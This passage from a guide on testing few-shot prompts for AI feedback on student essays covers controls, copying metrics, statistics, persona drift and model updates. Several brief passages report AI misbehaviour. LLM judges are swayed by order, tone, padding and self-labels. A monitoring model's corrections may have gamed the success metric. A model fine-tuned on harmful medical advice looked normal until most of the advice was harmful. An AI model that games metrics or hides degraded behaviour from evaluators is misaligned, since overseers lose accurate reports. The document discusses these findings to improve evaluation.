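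The kind of filler can matter a great deal. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model scored 59.1% on a knowledge test with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. A better control is ordinary prose in the same layout as the examples. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) replaced data-science guidance with instructions for setting up an office supply station, within 1% of the same token count. For examples of feedback, the filler could be recipes in the same tags.

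### Telling a broader conception from copying

A model can pass all these comparisons and still have learned something narrow. The test drafts should therefore include genres and faults that the examples don't. If the prompt contains the bus letter, which ignores its reader, and the bats explanation, which has a factual mistake, the test could include drafts like these:

| | Fault in the examples | Fault not in the examples |
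|---|---|---|
| Genre in the examples | A letter asking for longer lunches that ignores the cooks | A letter whose two requests conflict |
| Genre not in the examples | A speech to parents that tells them what they already know | A ghost story that reveals the ghost too early |

Good comments on the ghost story would be the best evidence of a broader conception, because no example in the prompt shows how to write them. The test set also needs drafts with nothing wrong and drafts whose main problem is grammar, because otherwise a model that had merely stopped mentioning grammar would look like a success.

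The developer can also revise a draft to answer the model's question, then run the new version. If the output includes a question about who will supervise the library until five, the developer can add "Mr Khan has offered to stay until five" to the letter. If the new output includes the same question, the model isn't responding to the draft.

Borrowed wording is easy to measure. Suppose the model writes this about the library letter:

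> The head teacher will want to know whether anyone else would stay until five. Who could you ask?

This comment contains 14 three-word sequences, excluding any that cross a sentence boundary, and eight of them (57%) also appear in the example comment about the bus. The developer should compare that figure with the overlap when the prompt has no examples, since some phrases are common in all feedback. The comment happens to suit the library letter, so copying the words did no harm here, but the same words in a comment on the ghost story would be a bad sign.

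A model can copy the subject of an example comment even when it uses new words, which is one reason to reorder the examples. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) measures copying with a "copy rate", the share of answers that match the label of the most recent example. For feedback, this would be the share of comments that are the same kind as the last example comment, measured in each order.

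A prompt can change a model's wording without changing the advice it gives. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared comments from six models with 3,021 comments by 61 teachers. Simple fixes that require no judgement made up 73% of the models' comments and 48% of the teachers'. When prompts asked for varied responses, GPT-5.2's comments shared fewer phrases with one another, but simple fixes fell by only 9% across the models. Comments that asked students to interpret their ideas used more varied words but still made up less than 5% of the total. These prompts contained no examples, but the same could happen with few-shot prompts.

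Tan and colleagues also replaced quotations from the essays with a placeholder before measuring variety. The quotations make two corrections look different even when the student would need to make the same change.

Counting kinds of comment has the opposite weakness, because a comment can be the right kind and still be useless. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on the teachers' comments and tested them on new assignments. Of the acceptable comments, 41.5% contained questions, compared with 27% in the training data. Some were stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" Counting only questions would have made this look like progress, although a quarter of all the fine-tuned models' comments were inaccurate or irrelevant. The developer needs to count the kinds of comment and also rate how well each comment fits its draft.

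### When a model does the judging

Sorting and rating hundreds of comments takes time, so developers often give the job to another model. The biases of such judges have changed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked seven language models which of two answers was better, then changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the order. Judges sometimes change their verdicts when they get the same question twice, so the researchers subtracted those changes:

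```
bias = share of verdicts that change with the irrelevant detail
       − share that change when the prompt is simply repeated
```

Swapping the answers changed 37% of verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% from GPT-4o, two older judges, beyond the changes seen when the same comparison was repeated. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was at most 6%. But all five rated a good answer less favourably when it contained padding, and emotional tone and invented citations affected them at least as much as the older judges. Part of this may be sound judgement, since the emotional versions may have been less clear and a made-up citation deserves suspicion.

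Tone is a serious problem when testing feedback prompts, because the examples change it. "Your poor boots" is warmer than a typical model comment, and a judge might reward or punish that warmth without considering whether the comment is about the right thing. One precaution is to reduce each comment to a plain statement, such as "asks how many people would use a later bus", before the judge decides whether it addresses the draft's main problem. A person can then rate the tone of the original comments.

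Labelling work as the judge's own or another model's can also affect the score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a scale of 1 to 7. The average score was about 4.9 when the prompt described a set as the judge's own selection and 4.5 when it credited another model, regardless of who had actually selected it. Without labels, the judges did not generally favour their own selections after the researchers controlled for quality. The sets contained no writing by the models, so the study does not rule out that judges favour prose resembling their own.

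A judge's ratings also need checking against people's. *FeedEval* (2026) cites several studies in which model judges of feedback had only limited agreement with experts. People also disagree with each other. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers generally approved of a model's comments on English learners' essays, and students gave more likes than dislikes, but the comments the two groups preferred did not overlap significantly. A teacher could sort 100 of the comments without seeing the judge's answers, much as Almousa and colleagues did with three people. Divergence and F1, the overall scores described earlier, depend on the comments being sorted or matched correctly.

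### How many essays are enough

Suppose 30 of 100 comments are about the draft's ideas without examples, and 45 of 100 with them. If the two sets of comments come from different essays, the uncertainty is:

```
standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) = 0.068
95% interval   = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.068 = 0.02 to 0.28
```

The gain is 15 points, but the data fit anything from about 2 points, which hardly anyone would notice, to 28.

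Running both prompts on the same essays usually gives a more precise answer. Some essays invite a comment on ideas whichever prompt the model has, and with different essays in each group, one group may contain more of these by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question for this reason. Suppose the same 100 essays give these results:

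| | With examples: about ideas | With examples: about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples: about ideas | 25 | 5 |
| Without examples: about something else | 20 | 50 |

The totals are still 30 and 45. Only the essays where the kind of comment changed affect the difference, 20 in one direction and 5 in the other:

```
standard error = √(20 + 5 − (20 − 5)²/100) / 100 = 0.048
95% interval   = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.048 = 0.06 to 0.24
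```

To narrow the interval to 5 points either side, the developer would need about 350 essays if both prompts were tested on the same essays, or about 700 per prompt if they were tested on different ones. Using the same essays helps less when the two prompts' results on an essay are only weakly related.

Pairing also shows what the examples made worse. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's tests, a new prompt corrected eight of 49 answers but made nine correct ones wrong. Accuracy fell by only two points, though a third of the answers had switched between right and wrong. In the feedback test, someone should read the five essays that lost a comment on ideas, because the change may be an improvement if those students' sentences were impossible to follow.

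These formulas treat the essays as independent. If all 100 come from four assignments, the result may depend mostly on those four assignments. Miller found that allowing for related questions could make the standard error three times as large. Asking the model for several comments on each essay reduces the effect of its randomness but doesn't increase the number of independent essays.

A developer can also check the test itself by running the same prompt twice and comparing the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this as a "null test", in which any difference must be noise. In his experiments, most of the noise came from the model being tested rather than the AI judge, so adding questions helped more than improving the judge. He also argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after a change.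 This argument is weaker for few-shot examples, which may change features the judge is biased about, such as tone.

### Long conversations and contrary users

A prompt that works on a student's first draft may stop working by the tenth message. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD. Model judges scored how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale of 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

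Repeating the full description of the student slowed the decline by 35 to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27%. Specific corrections, written by another model that monitored the conversation, slowed it by 87%. But that model received scores on the same 18 symptoms used to measure success, so the corrections may have improved the scores more than they improved the acting. The prompts described the student rather than giving examples, and the effect of examples might last longer or fade sooner.

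Simpler behaviour may last longer. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a model with only 1.5 billion parameters was told to answer in French while the user wrote in English. Over eight turns, 78% of the conversations stayed entirely in French. It probably helps that each French reply becomes part of the text the model continues. Similarly, a model might keep to three short sentences long after it has stopped choosing its subject as the teacher would.

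*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the user's requests conflict with the original instructions. The models had to write three formal bullet points, but over eight turns the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. The gap between the models' predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard, levelled off instead of growing without limit. In a separate test with simulated customers, reminders of the goal usually reduced the gap. A stable gap can still be too large, though, and these were older models with at most 70 billion parameters.

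To test a feedback prompt, a developer could submit the same drafts at the start of a conversation and again after 10 and 20 exchanges, then compare the comments in pairs. Some of the conversations should include a student who writes "just fix my spelling". The developer has to decide beforehand whether the model should do so. If it should, the developer should mainly check the next draft, where the model should return to whatever matters most and not treat one request as a permanent rule.

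### New model versions

The model can change without the developer doing anything. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even when a model improves on average, some of its predictions can get worse. According to an earlier study that Mitra and Mahmud cite, 10.9% of individual predictions about toxic text got worse when providers updated their models.

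A model's settings can also affect test results. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on harmful medical advice, and its answers to other questions looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. A school that turns reasoning down to save money should therefore repeat its tests at the new setting.

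Saving the test drafts, the model's exact version and settings, and all the comments lets a later run use the same pairs. The developer should also rerun the prompt without examples. If the new model does equally well without them, the examples only add cost, and if it does better, they are now making its output worse.
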